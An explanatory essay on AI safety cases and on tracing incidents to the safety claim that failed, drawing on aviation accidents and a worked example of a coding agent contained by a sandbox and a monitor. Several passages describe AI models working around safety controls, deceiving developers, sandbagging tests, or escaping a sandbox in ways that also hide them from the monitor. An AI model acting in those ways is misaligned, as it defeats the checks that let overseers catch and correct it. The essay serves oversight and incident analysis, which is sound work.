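# Tracing AI incidents to the safety claim that failed

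## Safety arguments, incidents and what it means for a claim to fail

A safety argument is the reasoning behind an AI developer's decision that a system is safe enough to release. It leads from evidence, such as test results, to the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer may write it down or leave it implied. If the system later harms someone, investigators can ask what happened, who was responsible, and which statement in the safety argument was wrong. Identifying that statement is useful because developers reuse their reasoning. A company that overrated its monitoring software once has probably overrated it for every product that depends on the same software.

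A claim is a statement in the argument that can be true or false, such as "the monitor stops 90% of harmful attempts". Evidence is what the developer offers to support a claim, such as measurements, expert opinion or a record of past use. An inference is the step from evidence to a claim, or from several claims to a broader one. Assumptions are conditions that the developer takes for granted, often about how or where people will use the system. Few developers argue that nothing can go wrong. Residual risk is the remaining risk that they acknowledge and accept.

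The parts of a safety argument can fail separately. Suppose a chatbot refuses all 500 dangerous requests in an English-language test, and its developer concludes that it refuses dangerous requests. A user then gets a dangerous answer by asking in Welsh. The claim was false even though the test result was accurate. The fault may lie in the inference or in an assumption about language, depending on how the developer wrote the argument. If the developer didn't write one, an investigator has to reconstruct it before locating the fault.

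### Safety cases

A safety case is a document that sets out the full safety argument for a given system and use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters in the late 1980s. As part of this change, regulators set safety goals and left developers and operators to show how they met them, instead of checking compliance with detailed rules. The theory was that rules would always lag behind the technology in a fast-moving industry.

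*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of a safety case for the most capable general-purpose systems. The objectives define "safe enough". The scope describes the system, the setting in which people will use it and the assumptions under which the case holds. The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, which is the fourth component. In the paper's sketch for an imaginary model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The scope allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software and for a certain amount of further training, and beyond that the developer must write a new case. The paper treats a system as unsafe until the developer has shown otherwise.

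Much ordinary testing already involves an argument of this kind. As the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, anyone who cites a capability test to show that a model is safe is implicitly arguing that the model can't do serious damage. The template sets out this argument for cyberattacks. The developer first divides the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It argues that only the easiest scenarios need testing, since a model that fails at those will very likely fail at harder ones. It then picks test tasks to represent the scenarios and explains why the results can be trusted, for example because the testers guarded against the model underperforming on purpose. Critics can dispute any of these steps before the model is released, and investigators can re-examine them afterwards.

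Safety engineers have objected that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to the claim in AISI's cyber argument that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The claim rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. This is a serious gap for tracing failures, because if the claim proved false but the evidence was accurate, the faulty step would be one that nobody had written down.

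Their larger complaint is that AI researchers have mostly concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model, which they justify with tests in which nothing bad happened. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the system is retired, so it records their choices and the reasons for them. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the case. An AI developer might reply that they have to rely more on tests because nobody yet knows which training choices reliably produce a safe model. That is probably true, but relying more on tests makes the safety argument weaker and gives an investigator less to go on.

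Experience in older industries does not show conclusively that safety cases work, either. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that making a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger publicised by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. They also note that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a means of regulation. An explicit argument can still be wrong throughout, but it allows an investigator to find where it is wrong.

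### What frontier developers publish

Most of what the leading developers publish as of late 2026 is less explicit than a safety case. Several have a safety framework, a company-wide plan for evaluating and controlling their most advanced models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these frameworks use similar methods but differ in how they define risk levels, how often they require tests and how much developers commit to doing when a model reaches a threshold. A developer could follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if the thresholds were poorly chosen. Buhl and colleagues therefore say that in a safety case the developer must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

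With each major model, developers also publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some statements in these cards are precise enough to check. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls, or starting helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Other statements describe a capability and leave the developer with a further claim to defend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that OpenAI strengthened the model's protections accordingly. The safety of the release then depends on the claim that those protections are strong enough for that capability. Google DeepMind publishes separate framework reports on individual models. In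 the one for Gemini 3 Pro, it acknowledges that its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse are highly uncertain because historical data is lacking.

Anthropic goes furthest towards a written argument in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Unlike a system card, which accompanies one release, a risk report covers all the models in public use and some that only staff can use. Anthropic must estimate the risk remaining after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

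*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company avoided the term "safety case" because the team was describing the level of risk as it saw it, not arguing that the company had met a level fixed in advance. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) adds that in other fields the term implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have. The difference matters to an investigator because a description of the risk as "very low" is much harder for an event to contradict than a fixed limit.

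The pilot report nonetheless shows that writing an argument down can expose an unstated assumption before an incident does. Its team had expected to make three large arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it had no inclination to, and that staff would catch it if it tried. None held up well enough by itself, and the team ended with a few dozen small claims and nine pathways to catastrophe, each with its own explanation of why the risk was low. The unstated assumption was about file permissions, where Bowman reports that the team found a problem nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter in two or three of the pathways.

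Later reports number their main claims. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, has four, including that the model could not undermine tests of its own alignment, meaning tests of whether its behaviour and aims are the intended ones. The August report has eight, the first of which is that Anthropic's models do not have strong abilities to act covertly. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. An investigator would want to know which claims depend on which.

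The conclusions are still expressed in words rather than numbers. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card's summary, which had described alignment risk as "low" although a later section described it as "very low". It is hard to name an observation, short of a catastrophe, that would show which description was right. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out one of its capability thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

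Outside review helps somewhat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the part of the February report on automated research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey of model use that Anthropic cited gives little evidence about overall risk. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomes risk reports but observes that they still rest largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

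A claim can also fail without any known harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic discovered that its February report had left out the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it still changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low" because the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. The argument failed in its scope, which didn't cover every place the models were in use.

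### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official and semi-official definitions and finds that they do not agree on this distinction. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an incident only if it leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" similarly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts "near harm" events, and another repository, AIAAIC, includes events that potentially cause harm.

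California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. The fourth doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

If an agent breaks out of its test environment and an engineer shuts it down before it does any damage, the AI Incident Database could list the event. The OECD's definition would not count it as an incident, and in California the classification would depend on whether the agent had used deception and how much it had raised the risk of catastrophe. Whichever definition applies, the event is useful to someone checking a safety argument, because the escape is evidence about the claim that the environment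 would contain the agent, even though nobody was harmed. A collection limited to events that caused harm leaves out much of the evidence about which safety claims are weak.

Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues say it is unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. A developer that promises to keep harm below a certain rate needs to answer these questions, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the system has exceeded that rate.

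### An example: one severe harm in a million tasks

A hypothetical AI coding agent writes and runs software for customers. Its developer claims that it causes severe harm in at most one task per million. Testing that figure directly would take millions of tasks, so the developer derives it from three smaller claims. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while a separate program called the monitor watches its actions and stops those that look harmful. An "attempt" is any action that would cause severe harm if nothing stopped it, regardless of why the agent takes it.

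| Label | Statement | Place in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The agent attempts something harmful in at most 1 task per 1,000 | Gives the factor 1/1,000 |
| C2 | The sandbox contains at least 99% of attempts | At most 1/100 of attempts get out |
| C3 | The monitor stops at least 90% of harmful attempts | At most 1/10 of attempts get past it |
| A1 | Test tasks resemble real use | Carries the test result behind C1 over to customers' tasks |
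| A2 | The monitor works as well on attempts that leave the sandbox as on others | Allows the developer to multiply C2's factor by C3's |

The evidence for C1 is a run of 3,000 test tasks with no harmful attempts. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of such a run would be about 5% (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), and at higher rates it would be lower. The developer therefore takes 1 in 1,000 as an upper bound with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but it may also be higher if the test produced no harmful attempts by chance.

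Severe harm requires an attempt that gets out of the sandbox and also gets past the monitor. The developer multiplies:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

The step from the test to C1, which comes before the multiplication, depends on A1. The test can only measure how the agent behaves on tasks like the 3,000 it included. If customers give the agent longer tasks, with real passwords and live databases, it might attempt something harmful in 5 of every 1,000 tasks. The bound on severe harm would then rise to 5 in a million, even with no errors in the test data. If the developer also measured the sandbox and the monitor on test tasks, C2 and C3 depend on A1 too.

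The last multiplication relies on A2. C3 covers the monitor's success rate on harmful attempts in general, but the calculation needs its success rate on the few that leave the sandbox. The two rates can differ widely. Under C2, up to 1,000 out of 100,000 attempts could get out. The monitor could stop 90,000 of the attempts, which satisfies C3, and still miss all 1,000 that get out, perhaps because the techniques that defeat the sandbox also hide the agent's actions from the monitor. C1, C2 and C3 would all be true, but the risk of severe harm could still reach 1 in 100,000, ten times the developer's figure.

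Now suppose that the agent wipes a hospital's patient records. The agent made a harmful attempt, the sandbox did not contain it and the monitor did not stop it, but that is true of every severe harm this argument covers, including the ones it permits. C3 allows the monitor to miss one attempt in ten, and this may have been one of those. Even if the true rate of severe harm were exactly one in a million tasks, the chance of at least one in two million tasks would be about 86%. The wiped records may therefore fall within the residual risk that the developer accepted, with every claim and assumption still true. Alternatively, a claim or assumption may be false. The agent may make attempts more often than C1 allows, the sandbox may leak more than C2 allows, the monitor may be worse than C3 states, the customers' tasks may differ from the tests, or the monitor may miss exactly the attempts that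 escape the sandbox. The harm alone does not show which of these explanations applies.

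## Working back from an incident to the flaw in the argument

To choose between these explanations, an investigator has to retrace the developer's reasoning. *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle* (2004), by the University of Virginia computer scientists Greenwell, Strunk and Knight, sets out a method for doing so. They treat a failure as evidence that the safety argument was wrong and organise the investigation around correcting that argument. They warn that it can be dangerous to keep running a system after fixing only the immediate cause, because the bad reasoning may remain.

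The method extends earlier work on keeping safety cases up to date. Many engineers had no systematic way to trace how a change affects a safety argument, so Kelly and McDermid (1999) developed one in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. Greenwell, Strunk and Knight apply the idea to accidents. The investigator takes the safety case as it stood before the failure and supposes that its top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is false. The investigator then works backwards through the supporting claims, evidence and assumptions until they find what was wrong, and forwards from there to find what else relied on it. If the developer used the same faulty assumption in arguments for other systems, those arguments have lost their support too.

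The investigator then writes separate lessons and recommendations. A lesson names an element that nobody may use any longer and explains why. In one of the paper's examples, the lesson is that a visual alert alone is not enough to notify an air traffic controller, because the controller might be away from the workstation. A recommendation proposes a replacement, such as adding a sound. The developer can reject the recommendation and find another solution, but can't keep relying on a visual alert alone. In ordinary accident reports, the call for change is usually in the recommendation, so a developer that rejects it as impractical may leave the flaw unfixed.

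Tracing an incident in this way requires an argument about the system itself. Some safety standards instead prescribe a development process, on the assumption that it will produce a safe product. Greenwell, Strunk and Knight point out that when such a product fails, the investigator can only criticise the process, and may find no clear link between any part of it and the failure. Investigators face much the same problem when an AI developer's whole argument is that it followed its safety framework.

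### The altitude-warning system

The paper's example is the minimum safe altitude warning system, software that alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be, so that they can warn the crew. The software compares the aircraft's reported altitude with a terrain map. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced it in 1977, after a 1972 crash near Miami. The FAA never wrote a safety case for it, so the paper reconstructs one from system descriptions, accident reports and communications with officials.

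In one reconstruction, the FAA originally assumed that controllers would notice low aircraft by reading the altitudes on their radar displays. The displays did not show terrain, so controllers also had to know the safe altitude for each area. After the Miami crash, the argument became that an automatic alert would be enough to notify the controller. Then, in January 1995, a small aircraft crashed in Georgia after the alert system had issued four warnings. The tower had only visual alerts, and the controller was busy with other duties and did not see them. The argument had never specified what counted as an alert, and the lesson was that an alert had to include sound.

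The worst of these accidents happened on Guam on 6 August 1997. Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the warning system originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. To reduce false alarms, the FAA installed software that suppressed alerts within 54 nautical miles. From February 1995 the system monitored only a ring one nautical mile wide, which was less than 4% of the original area and far from the runway. FAA evaluators noted this in July 1995 but required no correction. New software in 1996 kept the suppression, and the next evaluation, in 1997, did not mention it.

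A separate radar system did produce a visual warning, about six seconds before impact. Investigators later simulated the flight without the suppression. The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) states that the main system would have given a visual and aural warning about 64 seconds before impact, which would probably have alerted the controller. The NTSB listed the FAA's suppression of the warnings only as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue and the airline's training. It gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to check what he was doing.

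Greenwell and Knight (2003), in *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*, argue that the investigation of the Guam crash stopped too early. The NTSB made no recommendation about the warning system. They saw the underlying fault as the FAA letting local facilities change the software's settings without examining how the changes affected the safety case. Five months later, a Learjet crashed near Houston, where the system's minimum altitude for the approach was set to 100 feet instead of 402. Investigators had found the same kind of mistake at Dulles airport in 1994, and the FAA had completed a national review of the system between that discovery and the Houston crash.

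Greenwell, Strunk and Knight count seven relevant accidents between 1972 and 1998, and say that only three taught anything new. They suggest that at most those three would have happened if their method had been used, but say this is a hypothesis they cannot claim to have shown. It deserves some scepticism, because they knew about all seven accidents when they chose the wording of the argument, which probably made its weak points easier to see. They also left an awkward case out of the reconstruction, a 1996 accident in Maryland. Someone had taped heavy paper over the alert speaker, apparently because of frequent false alarms, so requiring sound as well as a visual alert would not have helped.

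### Six possible findings

When a safety argument accepts some residual risk, the developer may have anticipated an incident and correctly judged it to be rare (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*). Greenwell, Strunk and Knight's claim that any failure shows a flaw in the original argument is therefore too strong for such arguments. With that correction, an investigator can turn the method into a series of questions. The examples below are hypothetical.

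| Question | Finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the argument address this hazard? | If not, the hazard was never addressed | A safety case for a model that summarises medical notes covers invented diagnoses. Nobody considered that doctors would stop reading the original notes, and one of them misses an allergy. |
| Did people use the system under the conditions that the argument assumed? | If not, an assumption about use or environment broke | A developer approves a refund agent on condition that staff review each payment. A shop later switches the review off. |
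| Was the evidence accurate? | If not, the evidence was wrong | A test shows 98% refusals of dangerous requests, but the grading script counted crashed replies as refusals. |
| Did the evidence support the claim? | If not, the inference did not hold | A chatbot refuses dangerous requests in single messages. Its developer concludes that it will also refuse when a user spreads the request over a long conversation. |
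| Does the claim hold up when someone measures again? | If not, the evidence was sound but the claim was false | A coding agent makes no harmful attempts in 3,000 representative tests, and its developer claims at most 1 per 1,000. The true rate is 1.5, and the developer was lucky. |
| Was the harm within the limit that the developer accepted? | If so, nothing broke and a residual risk came true | A safety case allows a scan-reading model to miss 1 tumour in 1,000. After a missed tumour, an audit of 50,000 scans with tumours finds 40 misses, or 0.8 per 1,000. |

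An investigator should go through all the questions even after finding a flaw, since an incident can expose several. They should also check that each flaw contributed to the harm. The refund agent's developer may have tested its politeness badly, but that didn't contribute to the unreviewed payments. Later sections cover formal tests of causation. If the investigator can't answer a question from the records, they should say so instead of choosing the most plausible finding.

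A bad inference and an unlucky measurement are easy to confuse because in both cases the evidence is accurate but the claim is false. The difference is whether it was reasonable for the developer to infer the claim from the evidence available at the time. With a true rate of 1.5 per 1,000, 3,000 tests would all come back clean about 1% of the time. The coding agent's developer used a 95% confidence level and so accepted a small chance of this kind of error. The chatbot's developer had no evidence about long conversations, and more single-message tests would not have supplied any.

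Knowing the physical cause of an accident is not enough to identify the flaw in the safety argument. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the loss of the Nimrod over Afghanistan as a technical failure in which leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The correction needed depends on whether the safety case missed that hazard or mentioned it but relied on bad evidence that it was under control.

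The Guam crash is an example of a broken assumption. The system covered the area around the airport when the FAA installed it and stopped doing so when the FAA changed the software. According to *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, the evidence after a change may reflect an old version of the system or old assumptions about its surroundings, and eventually the safety case no longer describes the real system. AI products are especially prone to this because a developer can replace the model behind a product, rewrite its instructions or give it access to new tools without the customer noticing.

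Developers have an obvious interest in the finding that the safety argument had no flaw. To support it, they need an accepted limit and a measurement showing that the system stays within it. The scan-reading model's developer has both. Calling the risk "very low" does not meet either requirement. An investigator should therefore check the other possible findings before reaching this one, and should not reach it just because they found no flaw.

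### How far two reviewers agreed

The procedure assumes that competent people can recognise a flaw in an argument. Greenwell and colleagues tested something close to this in 2006, although their aim was to find out how common fallacies are. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge of the field could analyse. Two of them read all three independently and marked any reasoning they thought faulty, then pooled their notes and agreed on which marked passages contained real fallacies.

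| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in Europe | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Managing Europe's airspace as a whole | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The last column follows from the others by subtraction. In the waste-storage case, the reviewers later decided that one of A's three objections was mistaken. Only eight (18%) of the 45 fallacies they eventually accepted had been noticed by both reviewers.

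Part of the gap in the aircraft-separation case arose because the argument repeated one faulty inference many times, and Reviewer A marked only the first few instances while Reviewer B marked them all. But counting that inference once makes the agreement look worse, because it was the only one of about 15 flaws in that case that both reviewers spotted. Each reviewer also marked two passages there as ambiguous or misleading, but they chose different passages. This is discouraging for the altitude-warning example, where the authors' explanation of the Georgia crash depends on noticing that "alert" was ambiguous.

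The reviewers did agree on one serious problem in the whole-airspace case. Its conclusion that the whole airspace was safe rested on the safety of each region and left out what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to the next. The paper's term for this is fallacious composition. The coding agent's developer would commit the same fallacy by multiplying the failure rates of the sandbox and the monitor without stating the assumption that links them.

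Fallacious composition is one of 33 fallacies in a taxonomy that the authors then compiled from five existing lists. They sorted the fallacies into eight categories, such as mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions and omission of key evidence. Several are familiar from AI testing. For example, a set of test prompts could be an unrepresentative sample if they are unlike customers' requests. Arguing from ignorance means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it, though the authors accept such an argument if somebody has searched thoroughly for counter-evidence. An investigator could use the taxonomy as a checklist, but the paper doesn't show that this would make reviewers more accurate or consistent. The authors planned to test that in controlled trials.

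The study had two reviewers and three documents, too few to estimate agreement reliably, and unlike an investigator, the reviewers had no incident to direct their attention. Even so, one person's finding is weak evidence that the flaw they named was the important one. It would be better for at least two people to work through the argument separately, compare notes and publish their disagreements with the conclusion. The study also suggests that a flaw can be real even if one reviewer missed it, since the two reviewers eventually accepted most of what either had found alone.

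People who study the same incident can still disagree about its cause. Johnson and Holloway's *A Technique for Showing Causal Arguments in Accident Reports* analyses the NTSB's report on a 2001 school bus crash in Omaha that killed four people. Most of the board blamed the state roads department for a hazardous work zone. One member accepted all the report's other findings but blamed mainly the driver's inability to keep the bus in its lane. They disagreed about which cause was primary. Tracing failed claims avoids some of this disagreement because the investigator doesn't have to rank them. For example, "the lane layout leaves drivers enough room" and "the driver can handle this bus" can both be false.

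### Accidents without a broken link

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), would object to looking for the broken part of an argument. In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, she urges engineers to move from preventing component failures to enforcing limits on how the whole system behaves. A software-heavy system can kill people even when every component does exactly what its designers specified. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare similarly distinguish component failures from design and requirements problems, and question the common assumption that a more reliable system is safer.

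According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), the altitude-warning system issued its alert too late to prevent a crash near Houston's Hobby airport, yet official investigators said it had "performed as designed" for the alert thresholds in that area. Nobody could have found the problem with that system by looking for a malfunction. The crash only comes close to being an accident in which every component worked, because the aircraft's own ground warning system stayed silent for reasons the investigators could not establish.

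Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. Regulators, managers, operators and software each control something below them by setting limits and receiving feedback. Accidents happen when the limits are inadequate, when nobody enforces them, or when missing feedback gives someone a false picture of the situation. Her method of investigation, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), has five parts:

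1. Define the system, the hazard and the safety limits that should have prevented the loss, and establish what happened.
2. Map who or what was supposed to control the hazard, and what feedback they received.
3. Ask why each of them acted as they did, given what they knew and the pressures on them.
4. Look for weaknesses that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.
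5. Recommend changes to the structure and check later whether they work.

Leveson's method of accident analysis has no step for picking a root cause. She argues that naming one encourages people to repair a single link in the chain of events and leave the reasons for the accident in place. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the company's chief executive said that a software fix would break the chain of events behind both. But the fix would not explain how Boeing came to design and approve the original software.

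The Guam crash supports her objection. An investigator working through the safety argument could report that the claim about coverage was false, and the FAA could respond by restoring the coverage. It did so 17 days after the crash. Controllers then received about 18 false alarms a day, so the pressure that had led the FAA to suppress the warnings remained. Greenwell and Knight suggest that the crew may have disregarded the altitude callouts in the cockpit because such systems were known for false warnings over Guam. An argument that counted the cockpit and ground systems as independent barriers would have missed that false alarms could weaken both.

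Defenders of the argument-based method can reply that a safety case may contain claims about organisations and interactions. "No facility changes its settings without a safety review" is such a claim, and it was false in the FAA's case. Greenwell and Knight draw almost the same lesson from Guam. The reply is only partly successful, because investigators can't trace a failure to a claim unless somebody wrote the claim down or thinks of it afterwards. Most published AI safety arguments focus on tests, so they would give investigators little to examine about management or maintenance.

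Leveson's objection therefore defeats the idea that an incident has a single flaw behind it, but identifying the flaws is still useful. A CAST analysis can show why a facility switched off its warnings, but the developer still has to decide which of its claims to withdraw and where else it has relied on them. The safety argument is the natural place to look for this. It makes sense to do the CAST analysis first, because it may reveal missing claims that an investigator who started from the safety argument would never have considered.

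### Which premise to blame

A different difficulty comes from the philosophy of science. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because the prediction also depends on other premises, for instance about the instruments. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951 to knowledge in general. Philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine problem. Applied to the coding agent, whose argument has claims C1 to C3 and assumptions A1 and A2, it runs:

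(C1 and C2 and C3 and A1 and A2) → the system is safe enough

If the system turns out not to be safe enough, at least one of the five premises is false, but this doesn't show which one. A developer that wants to protect its claim about the monitor can always blame the customers' unusual tasks. In this case, a single accident may not even show that the system isn't safe enough, since it may fall within the accepted risk.

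Astronomers faced the same choice in the nineteenth century, when Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were no further planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, some of them proposed another hidden planet. Nobody found one, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory. In both cases, astronomers could not tell from the failed prediction alone which premise to give up, and they needed further observations that tested the premises separately.

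An investigator can often do the same. Suppose that they initially see a 10% chance that the agent's monitor stops none of the attempts that leave the sandbox, which would make A2 badly wrong. To keep the sums simple, they assume that otherwise the developer's figure of one severe harm per million tasks is exactly right. The agent wipes the hospital's records within its first 10,000 tasks. Harm that early has a probability of about 1% if the developer's figure is right, and about 9.5% if the monitor stops nothing that leaves the sandbox, since the rate is then ten times higher. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the monitor is useless in these cases:

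(0.10 × 0.095) / (0.10 × 0.095 + 0.90 × 0.010) ≈ 0.51

With the accident as the only evidence, the probability that the monitor is useless against escapes rises from 10% to about 51%, which is too uncertain to count as a finding. The investigator then tests the monitor on three different sandbox escapes in a closed environment, and it misses all three. If A2 were true and the trials were independent, this would happen once in a thousand times. The three misses raise the probability that the monitor is useless against escapes to about 99.9%.

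The calculation leaves out other possible causes, such as an agent that makes harmful attempts more often than C1 allows, and the initial 10% is a judgement. Someone who started at 1% would still end at about 99%, so good tests reduce the effect of the starting estimate. The Duhem-Quine problem is a sound objection to inferring the flaw directly from the accident, but it is much weaker once investigators can test the premises one by one. With AI systems, that depends on whether the developer has kept the model, the monitor and the records.

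### Hindsight and unwritten arguments

People who know how a story ends tend to think the ending was predictable. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told judged that outcome more likely than those who weren't, and were largely unaware that knowing it had affected their judgment. Investigators always know the outcome, so they are open to the same bias. Once they learn that a user got a dangerous answer by asking in Welsh, the absence of Welsh from the tests looks like negligence, although the developer may have had thousands of equally plausible gaps to worry about.

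Among the six findings, hindsight distorts judgements more than matters of fact. An investigator can establish whether people used the system as the argument assumed, or whether a grading script counted crashes as refusals, without deciding whether anyone should have known. Whether an inference was reasonable, or whether a developer should have thought of a hazard, is a judgement. To check these judgements, an investigator could show the original argument, without the outcome, to reviewers who haven't heard of the incident, along with several arguments for systems that did not fail. If the reviewers object just as often to the arguments for the successful systems, the supposed flaw may be obvious only in retrospect. This wouldn't work for a famous accident, and the low agreement in the 2006 study suggests that it would need more than two reviewers.

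The flaw is hardest to identify when the developer never wrote the argument down, because the investigator's wording of it can determine the finding. Greenwell, Strunk and Knight inadvertently show this by describing the weakness of visual alerts in two ways. When they explain their method, they describe it as a false assumption that a controller would see any alert. When they reconstruct the FAA's argument, they describe it as an ambiguity in the word "alert". Another investigator could say that nobody had addressed the hazard of a busy controller. All three accounts fit the Georgia crash, but each would lead the FAA to look for similar mistakes in a different place.

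Investigators can limit this freedom by using only documents from before the incident, asking the people who approved the system to confirm or correct the reconstruction, and publishing more than one version where the documents allow it. A finding that holds in every reasonable version is fairly safe. In the Georgia case, all three versions imply that a visual alert could not be relied on to reach the controller. A reconstruction can therefore show what to repair even when it can't show what the developer believed. Findings about the developer's reasoning need much more caution, especially if they are used to assign blame.

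Of the four objections, this one weakens attribution in AI the most today, because most developers still leave large parts of their arguments implicit. It is also the easiest to remove, since it no longer applies if the developer writes the argument before release. Aviation eventually moved in that direction. EUROCONTROL (2008), the European air traffic organisation, published an outline safety case for altitude-warning systems 31 years after the FAA put its own system into service.

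## Writing claims that operation can prove wrong

A developer can write down its whole argument before release and still leave an investigator nothing to test, for example by claiming that "the monitor reliably catches harmful behaviour". If the monitor misses ten attempts in a month, the developer can reply that the monitor caught the others, that the ten weren't really harmful, that the customer had an unusual set-up or that it was a bad month. Each reply might be honest and is compatible with the claim, so no number of missed attempts would show the claim to be false.

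A version that could fail would read: "C3: The monitor stops at least 90% of the harmful attempts that version 4 of the agent makes in customers' tasks between January and March." It has five parts that the vague version lacks.

| Part | In this claim | What the developer could argue without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named quantity | The share of harmful attempts that the monitor stops | These misses are not what "reliably" referred to |
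| Threshold | At least 90% | The monitor is still fairly reliable |
| Population | Attempts by version 4 in customers' tasks | The claim never covered this customer or this version |
| Time span | January to March | The average will recover over a longer period |
| Identifier | C3 | The incident concerns some other part of the argument |

The identifier lets a test result, an incident report and the safety argument for another product refer to the same claim. It also makes revisions visible. If the developer lowers the threshold to 85% after a bad quarter, the new claim should get a new identifier, so that nobody mistakes it for the one customers relied on.

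A precise number can still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic reported that monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That figure depends on the monitoring as well as the model, and a worse monitor would have produced a lower one. To make a claim about the model's behaviour, Anthropic would also have to estimate how many cases its monitoring misses.

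### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products that first appeared in 2020, requires developers to attach measurements to their claims. Each measurement, called a safety performance indicator (SPI), has a threshold and is linked to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim counts as violated. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within limits. The indicator may detect only some of the ways the claim can fail. A large safety case will also contain many claims with no indicator.

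*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes the purpose more cautiously. Developers collect evidence to support a claim, mostly before an assessment, and use indicators to detect situations in which the claim might be false. "Might" is the right word when the indicator is a count of rare events, because chance alone can push the count over the limit. The coding agent's developer allows one severe harm per million tasks, or two in 2 million. Even if the true rate were exactly at that limit, about 32% of 2-million-task periods would have three or more harms, so a developer that withdrew its claim at the third harm would often be withdrawing a true one.

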